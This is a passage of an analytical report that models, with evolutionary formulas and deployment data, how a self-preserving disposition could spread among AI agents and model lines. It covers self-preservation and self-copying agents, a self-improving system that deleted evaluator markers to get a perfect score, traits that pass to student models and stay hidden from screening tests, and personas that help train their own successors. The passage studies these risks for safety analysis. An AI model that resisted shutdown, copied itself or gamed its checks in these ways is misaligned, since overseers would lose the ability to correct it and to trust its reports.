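A reset factor can also be greater than 1. If training happens to reward agents for staying in operation, a new release may have more carriers than the old one. Retraining that raised their share from 0.01% to 1% would have the same effect as 95 periods of selection at s = 5% (own calculation).

Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection with that of direct changes to behaviour. In their main example, one member in 10,000 starts with the behaviour that best suits a new environment. They measure how many generations the population needs to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses by behaving less well:

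- With selection alone, which they call Darwinian evolution, it takes about 145 generations.
- With inherited learning, or Lamarckian evolution, it takes 22. The poorly adapted members close 10% of the remaining gap to the best behaviour each generation and pass on the improvement.
- With agent-directed evolution, it takes 6.2. These members also try out a random variant of themselves each generation before learning. With ten variants, of which they keep the best, it takes 3.9.

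The odds formula gives about 141 generations (own calculation), close to the figure for selection alone. The better behaviour has a relative advantage of about 8.4% and has to spread from one in 10,000 members to roughly 90%, the share at which the lost growth has fallen by 99%.

The difference between 145 and 22 comes partly from Lo and Zhao's choice of parameters. In their model, learning has the faster long-run rate if it closes more than s/(1 + s) of the gap each generation. That threshold is 7.8% here, and they set the learning rate at 10%. But the initial rarity of the best behaviour matters more, because it delays only selection, which depends on a rare lineage multiplying. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty.

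Developers may not notice which behavior their training rewards. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions with the best scores. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that its evaluators used to detect made-up tool use. In the model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct a faulty evaluation, but this is slow when the evaluation is only slightly wrong, because the better-behaved lineage has only a small advantage.

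### Traits that pass through training data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which gives a disposition another way to pass between generations. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too.

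*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this step ten times. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each teacher's numbers, another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on. The teachers named owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students named owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model named owls in none of its 300 answers.

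More complex traits can be passed on the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where hacking the game was the only way to win. Students trained only on numbers the teacher generated tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names, although it had seen neither names nor French in training.

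| Trait | Untrained model | Teacher | Student | Part of the teacher's gain passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming owls (Vo and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 55.6% | 56% |
| Trying to hack a chess game (Dubiński and colleagues) | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% | 53% |
| Counting letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 48% |

In each case, about half of the teacher's gain reached the first student (the last column was calculated for this report). The owl trait then faded more slowly, keeping an average of about 90% of its strength per generation. If we treat these figures as copying fidelities, carriers would need an advantage of about 80% to make up for the first step but only 11% for each later one (also calculated for this report). The comparison is loose because every student acquired some preference for owls, whereas h describes a trait that a copy either has or lacks.

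These are favourable cases for inheritance. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter that kept only numbers. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the trait didn't survive in a chain whose teacher wrote mostly words. Students in these experiments also trained only on the teacher's output, while a developer would mix such text with a lot of other data. In the chess test, students were given the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as its text, and outsiders usually can't see those probabilities.

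Inheritance is much weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests with Pythia-160M, a small open model. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the target animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different random weights and saw their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the median gain to 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

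*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. The two results are compatible, since Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any that worked. A disposition could pass this way between successive models that a company builds on the same base, but it is unlikely to spread far between companies.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that it comes from low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. In that study, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all of the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of the weights in Pythia-160M, so the low-rank method doesn't seem to be essential, at least in small models.

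None of this work measured self-preservation, but one finding matters for any screen. When Vo and colleagues retested the tenth-generation students without the default instructions used in training, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl, yet the trait was still detectable inside the models on every question. When they added the internal difference between these students and the original model to an untouched copy, the copy named owls in about 19% of answers, even without the default instructions.

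A screen that tests agents under the wrong instructions could therefore miss carriers. Suppose it catches 95% of carriers that show the trait, but half of all carriers don't show it during the test. The developer would think the reset factor was 0.05, when it was about 0.53. With a 5% weekly advantage and 26 weeks between releases, the odds would almost double each cycle instead of falling by more than 80% (own calculation). However, it is still unclear whether a model that shows no sign of a trait can pass it on, because nobody has continued a chain from such a model.

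### Personas and the weights they run on

In 2025, some users of GPT-4o shared prompts that brought out mystical characters claiming to have awakened. These characters became known as spiral personas, after one of their recurring themes. A persona spread when it persuaded a user to post its prompt and other users ran that prompt on the same model.

OpenAI trained its models not to support these personas and sent suspicious conversations to a different model. It later retired GPT-4o, the model the personas ran on, from ChatGPT. The prompts are still online, and some users tried them on other models, but the results rarely resembled the original persona closely. So h was close to 100% for the text but fell sharply for the persona when the weights changed.

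A later experiment tested whether a persona could get past this obstacle with better tools. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make it a good host for an awakened persona from Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve, and used the answers to help produce 50 new conversations. The researchers trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on only those 50.

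The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives, without the persona's prompt. The scores were −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o, +0.88 for the trained host and +1.38 for its successor. The trait grew stronger in the successor, unlike the fondness for owls, which faded. One likely reason is that the 50 conversations were about the trait, and the persona had helped choose their content. On a Llama model from a different developer, the same conversations raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.42.

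The researchers also asked the original persona to tell its own answers from its successor's. When both models had the persona's prompt, it was right in 29 of 50 cases, which is no better than guessing. But this is weak evidence of faithful copying, because the persona also mistook the answers of an ordinary GPT-4o, given only the prompt, for its own in 39 of 50 cases. Since the prompt alone was enough to mislead the persona, the test shows little about what the training added.

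The experiment shows that a persona can help prepare new weights for itself if people give it a capable assistant and access to training. Because the researchers set up each step, we can't infer how often that would happen without them. OpenAI could suppress the spiral personas because it controlled GPT-4o's weights and was willing to train against them, and because no other developer offered them a suitable model. If someone had trained a public model to host the personas, OpenAI's reset would not have reached those copies.

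## Can chance or a stronger trait settle the outcome first?

The odds formula gives averages, which are unreliable when there are only a few carriers. Suppose a fleet has one carrier, and operators copy carriers 2% more often than other agents. Almost half of the time, they will retire that agent before copying it, and the disposition will disappear.

### Why a favoured trait usually dies out

According to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, R. A. Fisher realised in 1922 that one can treat this problem by studying the carriers of a new, very rare mutation in isolation from the rest of the population. Each carrier leaves a random number of offspring, each of those does the same, and the line either dies out or grows too large to be lost by chance.

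In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used this approach to estimate that if carriers leave 1 + s offspring on average, a single carrier's line survives with probability about 2s. At s = 2% that is about 4%, so a favoured trait that starts with one carrier disappears about 24 times out of 25.

Haldane's rule of 2s holds only for small advantages. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* describes a simulation that put one favoured variant into a population of 250,000 and ran 200,000 times for each value of s. The variant's success rate was close to 2s at small s but fell below it as s increased. At s = 50%, the rule predicts certain success, but the actual chance is about 58% (own calculation, assuming offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution).

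The rule also assumes that chance differences in how many offspring members leave are fairly small. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form as 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring per member. Haldane's 2s applies when ρ² = 1.

AI operators could easily produce a much larger variance in the number of copies each agent leaves. Suppose that each period they pick one agent in 100 as a template and replace the whole fleet with 100 copies of each template. The variance is then about 99, and the line of a single carrier with a 2% advantage survives about 0.04% of the time. Even with 100 carriers, the chance that any of their lines survives is only about 4% (own calculation). In the family trees of open models, a few models have most of the descendants, which suggests that copying can be this uneven.

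### The Moran process

For a fleet with a fixed number of places, the statistician Patrick Moran's 1958 model gives an exact answer. At each step, operators pick one member to copy and one to retire, so the population stays at N. A carrier is r = 1 + s times as likely as an ordinary member to be picked for copying, and both are equally likely to be retired. If there are i carriers at the start, the chance that they eventually fill the whole population is

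chance = (1 − 1/r^i) / (1 − 1/r^N)

The formula is easier to follow from the carriers' point of failure. Whenever their number changes, it is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Let q be the chance that a single carrier's line dies out in a population with no size limit. The first change removes the carrier with probability 1/(1 + r), which is 49.5% at s = 2%. Otherwise there are two carriers, and both of their lines die out with probability q². Therefore

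q = 1/(1 + r) + q² × r/(1 + r)

and the solution below 1 is q = 1/r. All i lines die out with probability 1/r^i, and subtracting this from 1 gives the top of the formula. The bottom corrects for the population's limited size, since carriers are safe once they fill all N places. In a large population it is practically 1.

In a population of a million with s = 2%, a trait that starts with one carrier takes over about 2% of the time, and one that starts with 100 carriers takes over about 86% of the time. One carrier's chance is about s rather than 2s because some members in Moran's model happen to last much longer than others, which raises the variance in offspring number to about 2.

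The table gives the chance that carriers fill a population of a million (own calculation).

| Carriers at the start | No advantage | s = 1% | s = 2% | s = 5% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.5% | 18% | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The risk of losing all carriers by chance depends on their number, whereas the odds formula depends only on their share. If one agent in 10,000 is a carrier, a fleet of 10,000 has one carrier, which has a 2% chance of succeeding at s = 2%. A fleet of a million has 100 carriers, and a fleet of ten million has 1,000, which are almost certain to succeed. About 150 carriers are enough for a 95% chance (own calculation), so even a tiny fraction of a large fleet is fairly safe from chance loss.

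The s in these formulas is the advantage over a member's lifetime, which matches the advantage per turnover period only if operators replace about as many members each period as the fleet contains. If they replace only a tenth of the fleet each period, a carrier lasts about ten periods, and a copying advantage of 2% per period adds up to about 20% over its lifetime. A single carrier's line then has about a 17% chance of surviving (own calculation). So for the same growth per period, a carrier's line is more likely to survive when turnover is slow.

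Chance may also just delay the spread. If each new carrier has a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, an average of about 51 must appear before one does. With one new carrier a week, that takes about a year. A line that survives has usually had a lucky start, so it also spreads faster than the odds formula predicts. Starting from one carrier in a million, it passes half the population in roughly 500 periods instead of about 700 (own calculation).

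### When one decision covers a million instances

All of this assumes that chance affects each carrier separately, but it often affects many together. A developer can patch or retire a model everywhere with one decision, which may affect a million instances at once.

Biologists deal with such problems using the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as in the real one. For a disposition in the weights, the effective size may be closer to the number of model lines than to the number of instances. A line here means a model and everything that runs on it.

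Suppose there are 20 lines, one of which carries the disposition, and a developer sometimes abandons its own line and builds on another. In the Moran process with a 2% advantage (s = 2%), the disposition has a 6.0% chance of spreading to all 20 lines, compared with 5% for a trait with no advantage. Its chance of spreading to more than half of the lines at some point is 10.0%, compared with 9.1% without the advantage. A 2% advantage therefore makes little difference to one line among 20, although it almost guarantees success for a thousand independent carriers. An advantage of 10% would raise the chance of spreading to all 20 lines to 10.7%, and an advantage of 50% would raise it to 33% (own calculation).

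A disposition in agents' own files is different, because thousands of users may decide separately which agents to keep. But companies may copy and retire these agents in blocks too. If each block holds 25 agents and the 100 carriers in a population of a million fill four blocks, they count as only four carriers. At s = 2%, their chance of spreading through the population then falls from 86% to 7.6% (own calculation).

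The direction of copying also matters. Suppose 20 servers form a chain, and each can be overwritten only with a copy of the one before it. Whatever is on the first server eventually reaches all the others, so a carrier that appears on a random server has a 5% chance of taking over, however large its advantage. A company that refills every server from one master version uses a similar arrangement.

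A whole model line can suddenly disappear and return, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from applications to models from many developers. An export-control suspension removed Fable 5 for three weeks, until 1 July 2026. When it came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before.

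A disposition in Fable 5's weights would have dropped to zero on the gateway and then recovered completely, because the stored weights were enough to restart it. If the disposition had been in customers' notes or instructions instead, it would mostly not have come back with the model, because the customers were different.

### Traits carried along by a successful model

With so few lines, the outcome may have little to do with self-preservation. People choose models because they are cheap or good at a job, and every other trait in the chosen model's weights spreads too. Biologists call this hitchhiking when a gene with little or no effect of its own becomes common because it sits next to a useful one.

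Suppose 20 lines grow at different rates for ordinary commercial reasons, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points per period, and the fastest eventually displaces the rest. If one line has a self-preserving disposition that adds 2 points to its growth rate, its chance of being the fastest rises from 5% to only about 5.4% (own calculation, assuming normally distributed growth rates). The disposition spreads or disappears with its line, so its chance of spreading is close to the share of lines that have it.

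Market data suggest that commercial differences are at least this large. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of models with public weights, went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens to 17% in May 2026. Its odds therefore rose at least 20-fold in a month, doubling about once a week. An advantage of 2% a week would have raised them by 9% over the same month (own calculation). By July DeepSeek had a quarter of the tokens, while Google had fallen from nearly 40% in April to 11%.

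Price was part of the reason. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token and processed nearly a fifth of July's tokens. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how capable a model they need, then choose by price among models at that level. An earlier study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), found that price alone explained little about usage. Both findings can be true if a cheap model gains users only where it is good enough for the task.

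### How concentrated model use is

OpenRouter is another service that gives access to many developers' models. In the week to 7 December 2026, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens there and the next model 13 trillion, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The DeepSeek model processed 53% of the tokens that went to the ten most used models. Usage among those ten was about as concentrated as if it were split equally among three models (own calculation, one divided by the sum of the squared shares). Including less popular models would raise this effective number of models, but it would still be tiny next to the number of running instances.

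Requests to hosted models with public weights are also highly concentrated. In the sample from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), the most popular model family received 32% of requests, and the top two together received 57%.

The most-used models change quickly, though. In the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast led OpenRouter with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). A year later it was not in the top ten. Even if its usage had stayed the same, its share would have shrunk to about 0.3% (own calculation), because OpenRouter was processing 250 trillion tokens a week by late November. Over the same period, models with public weights rose from 31% of tokens to 78%.

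*The ATOM Report* (2026) records an even steeper fall. Meta's share of the tokens processed by open models peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) likewise found that the dominant models changed within a year, and that traffic spread across more models as it grew. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, November 2026) reported a half-life of six weeks for models in Vercel's data.

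Usage can also shift a lot in a single week. In the OpenRouter ranking for early December, Claude Opus 5.5's volume rose 46% from the week before, while Hy4 flash, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, fell 65%. The ratio of Opus 5.5's volume to Hy4 flash's therefore about quadrupled. A disposition with an advantage of 2% a week would need about 72 weeks to produce the same change (own calculation).

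These services probably overstate how readily AI users in general switch models, because they make switching so easy. On Vercel's gateway, it takes one line of code. Even on OpenRouter, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month covered by *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Larger companies often build on one main platform. Of the 162 companies that named a main platform for running agents in an August 2026 VentureBeat survey, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Ordinary users seem less attached to a single provider. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more assistants, though the sample was unusually tech-savvy.

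Which line is winning also depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. In late November 2026, closed models had about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens but nearly three-quarters of the spending. The choice of measure can also affect the trend. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that the market became more concentrated over time when measured by spending instead of tokens, with concentration among developers rising by 72%. The lead in spending can also change. On 30 November, Google's models received more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Tokens are probably the better measure for the spread of a disposition because they are closer to how much each model is running. But an expensive model may do the work that gives an agent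 more access or influence.

A line's current share is therefore a weak guide to whether its traits will last. Several lines may also keep their customers, with none winning outright. A disposition found in only one of them would then stay at that line's share of use, and would reach takeover only if that share passed half.

The estimate based on the share of lines also assumes that the disposition is unrelated to what makes a line successful. If training for long, independent tasks made models both more useful and harder to shut down, carriers would win more often than estimated. But in Masumori and Ikegami's treasure test, the more capable models were generally more willing to follow an instruction that would kill them, which suggests that carriers might win less often. Developers may also use similar data and training methods. If that put the disposition into ten of the 20 lines, the winner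 would have about an even chance of carrying it, even without selection for it.

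## How many turnover periods does AI deployment allow?

The odds formula measures time in turnover periods. Carriers that start at one in 10,000 with a 10% advantage need 97 periods to reach half of the population. That takes about four days if operators replace agents every hour, and 97 years if they replace them every year.

To compare such different speeds, we can define one period as the time an ordinary member lasts. If operators fill every empty place by copying, a rare carrier's advantage over one period, s, is roughly a + c, where a is its survival advantage and c is its copying advantage (own calculation).

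### The advantage needed for takeover in two years

The odds have to grow from 1:9,999 to 1:1 over n periods, so s has to be at least 9,999^(1/n) − 1. The table gives this minimum for two and five years (own calculation, assuming constant s and faithful copying).

| Length of a period | Periods in two years | s needed for takeover in two years | s needed for takeover in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
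| Hour | 17,520 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Day | 730 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Week | 104 | 9% | 3.6% |
| Month | 24 | 47% | 17% |
| Quarter | 8 | 216% | 58% |
| Year | 2 | 9,900% (odds grow a hundredfold) | 531% |

With hourly turnover, a carrier needs only one extra copy per 1,900 lifetimes, which nobody would notice. With monthly turnover, operators would have to be about half as likely to retire a carrier as an ordinary agent. With quarterly turnover, carriers couldn't take over through survival advantage alone, because s has to be 216% and a can't exceed 100%. Operators would also have to copy each carrier more than twice as often as an ordinary agent.

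The starting share again matters much less. With monthly turnover, carriers that start at one in a million need an s of 78% instead of 47%.

### Agent sessions

The shortest period with usable data is the agent session, one continuous stretch of work. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) covers three agents that ran on the chat service Discord for 22 days in February 2026. They ran 335 sessions, about five a day each, and wrote to their long-term memory files 71 times, about once a day each. At five sessions a day, an advantage of 0.25% per session would be enough for takeover in two years (own calculation).

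But one agent's sessions follow each other, and nobody chooses between them. Selection could act at this speed only if operators regularly started new sessions from some agents' saved state and not from others'. Five rounds of selection a day is therefore an upper limit, and the true number is probably far lower.

Settings also partly determine where a session ends. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, each agent kept a single session across all its scheduled runs. The limit was the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which ranged from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens.

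A new session inherits information from earlier ones only if someone saved it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, its low-priority service keeps the state of an interaction for seven days so that later calls can continue from it. After that, the history is gone unless the agent or its operator stored it elsewhere. Google Cloud also offers memory banks, which operators can link to an agent with a few lines of code. Operators manage these banks separately from their agents, so a bank can outlast the agent that filled it.

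### How long agents last

The best public data on agents' lifetimes come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, which by default prompts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between the first and last visible action of 15,082 accounts during the site's first twelve days. The median was 2.48 minutes. About 41% of accounts were still active after an hour, 24% after a day and 13% after three days. The median is misleading because 46% of the accounts acted only once, which makes their measured lifetime zero. Accounts that joined late also had less time to be seen again.

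A longer study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), followed Moltbook for 40 days and found a similar pattern among more active agents. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when the study ended. Both studies measure how long agents stayed on one site, not how long they existed, and an agent that leaves Moltbook may still be sorting its owner's email. If we nevertheless take 40 days as a generous estimate of a lifetime, two years contain 18 periods, and carriers need an s of about 66% (own calculation).

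Few new agents now replace the ones that leave. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 and had fallen more than tenfold by October 2026, with only a few tens of new agents arriving each day. With so few arrivals, carriers of a self-preserving disposition can gain share just by surviving longer, but the effect is small. If carriers had been 10% less likely to drop out at any moment, the ratio of carriers to ordinary agents would have risen by only 26% during a tenfold fall in the number of ordinary agents (own calculation, ignoring new arrivals). The paper also cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so one owner could retire dozens of agents at once, whatever their dispositions.

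Moltbook's agents inherit very little from each other. They fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every half hour and follow it, so a change to that file reaches all of them almost immediately. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instruction files in 40 days. When the site redesigned the checklist on 1 March, daily posts halved. Rate limits and content filters also took effect immediately, but the agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in the checklist. A self-preserving instruction in that file would reach every agent without selection, and the site could delete it just as fast.

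### How often developers release new models

Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available in just over five weeks. It released Argon on 13 October 2026, and Google Cloud lists Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Carbon is taking over from Argon, while Google offers Hydrogen to users of Flash, an older and cheaper line. The four models therefore aren't four generations, and the average gap between their releases, less than two weeks, isn't the turnover period.

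To count generations, we have to follow one model line at a time. Flash went from version 3.5 in May 2026 through 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 to Hydrogen in November, with releases an average of 44 days apart. OpenAI's release dates are listed on endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long companies support their software. If we count one main model per version number, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026 in eight steps, which took 58 days on average, though one took a week.

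Anthropic has released new Opus models at almost the same pace. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which appears to be one year after its release. If so, Opus went from version 4.6 in February 2026 to version 5.5 in September in four steps averaging 57 days each.

At these speeds, a model line goes through 12 to 17 generations in two years. A disposition that passes from release to release needs an advantage of about 75% to 110% per release (own calculation), which means its odds have to roughly double each time, despite the new training and tests that come with every release.

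### How long models stay in service

A model usually remains available long after its successor appears. The table gives the time from release to retirement for customers who use the models in their own software. Release dates come from endoflife.date for OpenAI, from the dates in the model names for Anthropic, and from Google's release log and *Gemini deprecations* for Gemini.

| Model | Released | Retired, or due to retire | Time in service |
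|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
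| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | October 2026 | 142 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 56 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 | 63 days |

Part of the apparent drop in model lifetimes comes from how the table selects models. It includes a model released in 2026 only if the developer has already retired it or set a retirement date, so it leaves out recent models that will last longer. For example, GPT-5.2 came out a week before GPT-5.2-Codex and is still in service with no retirement date.

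Still, Google has recently retired models very quickly. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, although it had promised customers an introductory price until the end of December. It kept the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so models aren't always retired in order of age.

If a turnover period lasts 12 to 16 months, the carriers' odds would have to grow 100-fold to 460-fold per period to reach takeover in two years (own calculation). No plausible survival or copying advantage is that large. A single decision by a developer could have such an effect, but compounding would not help explain it.

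A retired model's weights also leave no descendants in the places they occupied, because the developer or the customer chooses the replacement. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes Google's announcements, Google will automatically send requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December 2026. On Anthropic's own platform, requests to a retired model fail, so each customer has to pick a new one.

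Either way, the customer's instructions and saved notes carry over to the new model. A disposition in those files survives a retirement if the new model interprets them as the old one did. Because the switch from Argon is automatic, an unattended agent that used it will keep running with new weights, while one that used a retired Claude model will stop until somebody edits its settings.

A model can also stay in use after its official retirement. OpenAI may sell developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after shutdown, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms. These arrangements extend a model's existing deployments without adding new ones.

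### Fine-tunes of fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a public model passes on nearly all of its weights, so inheritance is strong, but the chains of descent are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tuned child in Hugging Face records, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 of three. About 79% of fine-tunes therefore came directly from a base model, and fewer than 6% had a great-grandparent (own calculation).

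For carriers to go from one in 10,000 to half the population in three steps, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would have to grow more than 20-fold at each step. Even the five-generation Granite family has only four steps, which would require tenfold growth at each.

Growth that large is conceivable here because open models tend to have many direct copies but few successive generations of copies. Based on the number of sibling pairs in the same records, the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings (own calculation). If one of the few very popular parents had a self-preserving disposition, thousands of its children could inherit it in a single generation through the hitchhiking described earlier, so one or two periods would be enough for this growth.

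The children don't always resemble the parent, either. The stated licence changes in 15% of parent–child steps and the stated task in 23%. These labels don't measure how faithfully a behavioural disposition is copied. But Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings' descriptions resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's, which suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction. If a popular training method weakened or strengthened self-preservation, it could do so across a whole generation at once.

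Fine-tuned versions of commercial models allow even fewer turnover periods. OpenAI retires them together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 it will stop letting its remaining fine-tuning customers train new ones. By contrast, Google Cloud has offered continuous tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash since November 2026, which lets customers keep training a model they have already tuned. A company that tuned its model every week on its own agents' work would have weekly turnover periods with strong inheritance, at least until Google retired the base model.

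### Does faster turnover come with weaker inheritance?

A disposition can spread quickly by compounding only if fast turnover and strong inheritance occur together. The table compares turnover speed with inheritance strength (own calculations).

| What turns over | Typical period | Growth in the odds needed per period | What the next period inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 5 hours | 0.25% | Saved files, if there are any |
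| Agents on Moltbook | Minutes to 40 days | Up to 66% | Nothing, unless an owner reuses the files |
| Releases in one model line | 6 to 8 weeks | 75% to 110% | Data, methods and perhaps weights, after new training |
| Models in service | 12 to 16 months | 100-fold to 460-fold | Customers' files, but not the old weights |
| Fine-tunes of fine-tunes | Seldom more than 3 steps in all | More than 20-fold | Nearly all of the weights |

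Sessions and short-lived agents turn over quickly and usually leave nothing behind. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, although OpenClaw gives each agent a file for lasting memory.

Fine-tuning combines few turnover periods with strong inheritance, but retirement is also slow and passes on none of the old weights. A longer wait between turnovers therefore does not in itself make a disposition more likely to be inherited.

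The most important exceptions have fast turnover and strong inheritance. The clearest example is an agent that copies its own folder to a new server. *Personality self-replicators* argues that such agents could be as hard to shut down as computer viruses, and that evolution could make the problem escalate quickly once it began, although it doesn't consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. If each carrier made one extra lasting copy every ten weeks, while the number of ordinary agents stayed the same, carriers would grow from one in 10,000 to half in less than two years (own calculation).

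Such an agent wouldn't need a large advantage, but it would need to remain able to copy itself for those two years. It depends on servers and on a company's model, and at current rates the company would probably retire that model before the two years are up. That could interrupt the spread even if the agent copies itself quickly.

A shared memory bank is a less extreme exception. If a company replaced its agents every day and gave the new ones the best performer's notes, a disposition in those notes would go through 730 turnover periods in two years.

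### Whether AI-run development shortens the wait

AI now does much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the real productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their value.

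AI also speeds up experiments. In one recurring test, a model has to make the code for training a small AI run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weaker and stronger models, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

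Releases have also become more frequent, though by much less than eightfold. The average gap between Opus models was about three months from version 4 to version 4.6, and then fell to about two. OpenAI averaged seven months between releases from GPT-4 to GPT-5, counting GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and has averaged about two months since (own calculation). We can't attribute all of this to AI, because competition also pushes companies to release sooner, and a company can give a smaller update a new version number.

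Making each version by training the previous one a little further may preserve more of the old dispositions than training a new model from scratch. If AI-run development leads to smaller, more frequent updates, it could therefore give a disposition both more turnover periods and a better chance of surviving each one.

Even so, dispositions with small advantages would spread slowly at this level. With s = 5% per release and a release every 58 days, carriers would take about 30 years to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If AI made releases eight times as frequent, this would still take almost four years (own calculation).

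Faster research shortens only some parts of the cycle. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if models produce code faster than people can check it, and the supply of chips sets another limit. Retirement dates depend mostly on what developers have promised their customers, so faster training wouldn't change them unless developers also changed their policies. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and tends to keep a model for a year or more.

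### Advantages that don't last

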